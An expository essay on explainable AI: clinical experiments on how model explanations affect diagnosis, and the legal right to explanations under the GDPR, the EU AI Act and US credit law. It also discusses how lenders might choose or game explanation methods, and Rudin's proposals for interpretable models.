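A faulty AI model can mislead doctors even when they see an explanation that makes the fault fairly obvious. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest x-ray, and judged the likelihood of three causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

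They judged two patients without help and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly chose about half of the participants to see image explanations as well. Accuracy without help was 73.0%, and the table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

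| | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, explanations recovered 2.3 points of accuracy (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have lowered accuracy slightly or undone more than half of the damage, but they almost certainly did not undo all of it.

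The explanations for the biased model highlighted parts of the x-ray unrelated to the illness. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice this and ignore the predictions. The participants answered a web survey and were younger than average, so clinicians at work might behave differently.

If the averages held in a hospital, a model without explanations would do more harm than good once it was biased for about 20% of patients. With explanations, that threshold would be about 33%. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that finding a biased model before anyone uses it matters more than adding explanations to it.

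### Other experiments with explanations

A recent review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of its roughly 50 studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant and amounts to about seven of the 875 readings. The map always came last, so this gain might have come from looking at the scan again.

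The lung-lesion experiment by Senoner and colleagues, which also used saliency maps, is better evidence of a benefit. The difference may arise because explanations help most when they make an answer easier to check. A highlighted spot shows a radiologist where to look for a lesion, and she can then decide for herself whether one is there.

Another of the eight studies randomly assigned 118 people to one of three explanation methods. Counterfactual explanations did better than LIME and a third method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, and higher trust is an advantage only if the model is trustworthy.

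There is less evidence about written explanations. According to *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, earlier research mostly tested whether language models' diagnoses were correct and neglected how their explanations influence doctors.

Technical training doesn't guarantee that people will use explanations well. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using explanation tools and surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. One tool was SHAP, a post-hoc method, and the other displayed the curves of an additive model, so the problem is not limited to post-hoc explanations.

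### Relying on validation instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current explanation methods can't reassure a doctor about an individual decision. They recommend validating models thoroughly by testing them on new patients, both where the models were developed and elsewhere. They still consider explanations useful for troubleshooting and auditing models.

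The results of Jabbour and colleagues support this position, since clinicians who saw plainly wrong explanations still followed the model. But a poorly designed validation can overstate how useful a model is. In the usual test of Epic's first sepsis model, predictions counted as successes even for patients whom doctors had already identified. An explanation that ranked antibiotic orders among the model's most important inputs could have led a developer to design a better test. Ghassemi and colleagues accept this kind of use.

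A second reply is that a doctor can't tell from average accuracy whether her patient is an exception. That's true, but she may not be able to tell from a saliency map either. The model's test results on patients of a similar age with similar conditions would be more direct evidence, if the hospital has data on enough such patients.

Validation is less useful to someone who wants to challenge a decision. A rejected loan applicant gains little from learning that the model is correct for 90% of applicants, because she wants to know whether it was correct for her. Several laws are meant to give people in her position an explanation.

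### The right to an explanation in Europe

Under Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

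The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in its preamble, which is not binding in the same way as its articles. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the regulation created no general right to an explanation, and that the Court of Justice would have to settle what the regulation did require.

The Court answered much of this question in February 2025. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the EU considered the case of a woman who had been unable to get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The phone company had refused her because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. (The Court had already ruled in 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it.)

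Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain facts about her equally, and sent her a score showing very good credit. The Austrian court handling the case saw clear signs that this information was false, because the real assessment had found that she could not afford €10 a month.

The Court of Justice ruled that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company could not meet this obligation by sending a complex formula or describing every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The system's complexity did not excuse the company from explaining. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

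An approximate explanation can satisfy this ruling if it simplifies what the model does without misdescribing it. A counterfactual satisfies it if the company has run the model on the changed data and confirmed the result. A surrogate model that uses different features does not, even if its outputs match the black box's for nearly everyone, because it describes a procedure the company did not apply. SHAP scores are harder to classify because they are computed from the real model but may not show the applicant how changing one fact would affect her result. The Court did not define how faithful an explanation has to be.

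The ruling also leaves the applicant limited means to check what she receives. An expert appointed in Austria had recommended giving her the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court did not require all of this. But a company that claims trade secrecy must give the protected information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access when disclosure would reveal a trade secret. A judge can therefore examine a model that the applicant cannot. The ruling binds other national courts facing a similar issue, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

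### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with the help of AI, which may fall outside the GDPR's rule on fully automated decisions. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring. If a decision significantly affects someone and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organization that used the system for an explanation. The organization must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

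A bank can satisfy the first part without any explanation method, by stating that an officer saw the score and could have overruled it. The second part may require a method if the score decided the outcome. Article 86 sets no standard of accuracy for approximate explanations, but an explanation that named the wrong factor would misstate a main element of the decision.

It is unclear when people can start to use this right. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act, citing delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for supervising and assessing AI systems. Under the amended dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, most of the Act has applied since August 2, 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But the rules that define high-risk systems apply to Annex III uses only from December 2, 2027. On a plain reading, the right to an explanation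 already exists, although a lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then.

Article 86 also leaves out much medical AI, because software in a medical device usually counts as high-risk under separate rules for regulated products. Those rules apply from August 2028.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law is narrower but more specific. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people refused credit to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons, and "your score was too low" does not qualify as one. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored.

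The commentary allows several ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people who scored at or just above the passing mark. These methods can give different answers, as in an invented example:

| | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 30 |
| Average for all applicants | 35 | 50 |
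| Average near the passing mark | 38 | 42 |

She falls furthest behind on credit history (20 points) when compared with all applicants, and on income (18 points) when compared with people near the passing mark. Both comparisons correctly describe the scorecard, and the lender may give either credit history or income as her main reason.

For a scorecard that only adds up points, the first comparison is the same calculation as SHAP with features treated as independent, so an attribution can satisfy the rule for models this simple. In a model with interactions, a factor has no fixed number of points, and the lender has to show in some other way that its stated reasons are accurate.

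The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in a 2022 circular that a lender can't excuse vague or inaccurate reasons by pointing to a complex algorithm. It also warned that lenders who use post-hoc explanations must be able to check how accurate these approximations are, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act, so it would remain even if the Bureau withdrew the circular.

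### When the explainer has an interest in the answer

The choice of explanation method matters more when whoever makes the choice benefits from the result. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging and scientific research, from adversarial ones, such as a disputed loan refusal. Everyone in a cooperative setting wants the most informative explanation, whereas a bank facing a complaint wants one that the applicant can't use against it.

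The bank doesn't have to lie. It can choose the explanation method, the method's settings, the exact model and, for methods such as SHAP, the reference data with which to compare the applicant. Bordt and colleagues show how much freedom some of these choices allow:

- In a German credit dataset with 20 features, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations under a common type of black box.
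- They took a typical person's counterfactuals from one model and tried them on a second model that had made the same decision. Fewer than half still worked.
- On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions but could have quite different SHAP explanations for a patient about whom they agreed.
- On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels.

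These are demonstrations on small public datasets, so they show what a company could do, not how often companies do it.

The choice of reference data can change a SHAP explanation. Suppose a lender's score is a person's income in thousands of dollars, plus 20 points for men. Half of all applicants are men, and the average income is $35,000 for women and $45,000 for men. A woman who earns $30,000 asks why her score is low. If the reference data include all applicants, SHAP gives her −10 for income and −10 for sex. If they include only women, it gives −5 for income and 0 for sex. The lender could defend the second choice as a comparison with similar people, but the explanation would hide that women score 20 points lower than men with the same income.

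LIME and some versions of SHAP run the model on unrealistic inputs, so a dishonest owner can go further and build a model that discriminates against real applicants but not on those inputs. The explanations will then describe the nondiscriminatory behavior. Bordt and colleagues note that an examiner might find this trick in the source code, but could hardly object to an ordinary-looking choice of model or settings.

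They conclude that explanations are redundant once an outside examiner can run the model. The examiner has to run it even to check that the explanations relate to the model. She could then ignore them and test directly whether the model discriminates, using data she chose herself.

This argument is persuasive for an audit of the whole system, but less so for one person's complaint. An audit may show that a lender treats women fairly on average but miss that it recorded one woman's debts incorrectly. A counterfactual gives her a specific statement that a court can check by running the model once.

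Regulators could also fix the explanation method, settings and reference data in advance. Bordt and colleagues object that no choice is uniquely correct. Even so, a fixed rule would stop lenders from picking the most convenient explanation after a complaint, much as accounting rules limit how companies report profits. Lenders could still choose a model that produces convenient explanations under the rule.

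Even when there is no single correct explanation, some explanations are unacceptable. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting did not match its real assessment, and the Court required the company to explain the difference.

Bordt and colleagues expect inherently interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting. A lender can't easily hide a 20-point bonus for men in a published scorecard, but it could choose, from many equally accurate scorecards, one that uses an innocent-looking proxy for sex.

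### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin objects that European law asks for an explanation without making clear whether it has to be accurate, complete or faithful. The 2025 ruling has since answered part of this objection. She suggests two rules that would regulate the choice of model instead:

1. For certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well.
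2. Alternatively, anyone who introduces a black box must report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The first rule depends on what "equally well" means. If the phrase allowed no difference, the rule might seldom apply, since the additive model in the TabArena benchmark was rarely the best method. If it allowed a small difference, a regulator would have to decide how many extra mistakes to accept in return for a readable model.

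Testing adds uncertainty. Suppose two models are equally accurate but disagree about 10% of people. In a test on 1,000 people, their measured accuracy could easily differ by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction. A company could use a small test either to claim that its black box is more accurate or to dismiss a real difference.

It is also easier to prove that a good interpretable model exists than that none does. Rudin would make companies responsible for searching for one, and suggests treating the sale of an unnecessary black box as a form of false advertising. A competitor or researcher could then challenge a company by producing an equally accurate interpretable model. Rudin's team did this for COMPAS with a short rule list, which was possible only because ProPublica had published the data.

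The second rule needs no threshold and would show buyers what they gain from a black box. But a company that wants to sell one has an interest in making the interpretable alternative look bad, for example by spending little time on its features. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage this. Independent testing on data the company has not seen would be a stronger safeguard.

Companies object that publishing a model destroys its commercial value. Rudin agrees that a company selling individual predictions could lose its profits to a simple public formula, and she sees policy as the only way around this. She proposes paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public, and expects academics and charitable foundations to be interested in such work. She also admits that applying the first rule too broadly could discourage companies from developing useful systems. The second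 rule threatens companies less, because they can report accuracy figures without revealing their formulas.

A second objection is that people will game a model they can read. Rudin replies that a system open to gaming was probably badly designed, and that raising one's credit score should require becoming more creditworthy. This reply works for a feature such as paying bills on time, but less well for features that only tend to accompany good credit, as with the borrower who improved her debt ratio by requesting a higher limit. Keeping the model secret does not fully prevent gaming either, since applicants can also learn what to change from an accurate counterfactual.

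The last objection is that interpretable models can cost more to build. Rudin answers that when the stakes are high, the harm from a flawed model outweighs this expense. But the developer pays for the extra work, while a prisoner may lose years of freedom because of a mistake in the score. Rudin compares this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which profited from their ratings without bearing the losses when the ratings were wrong.
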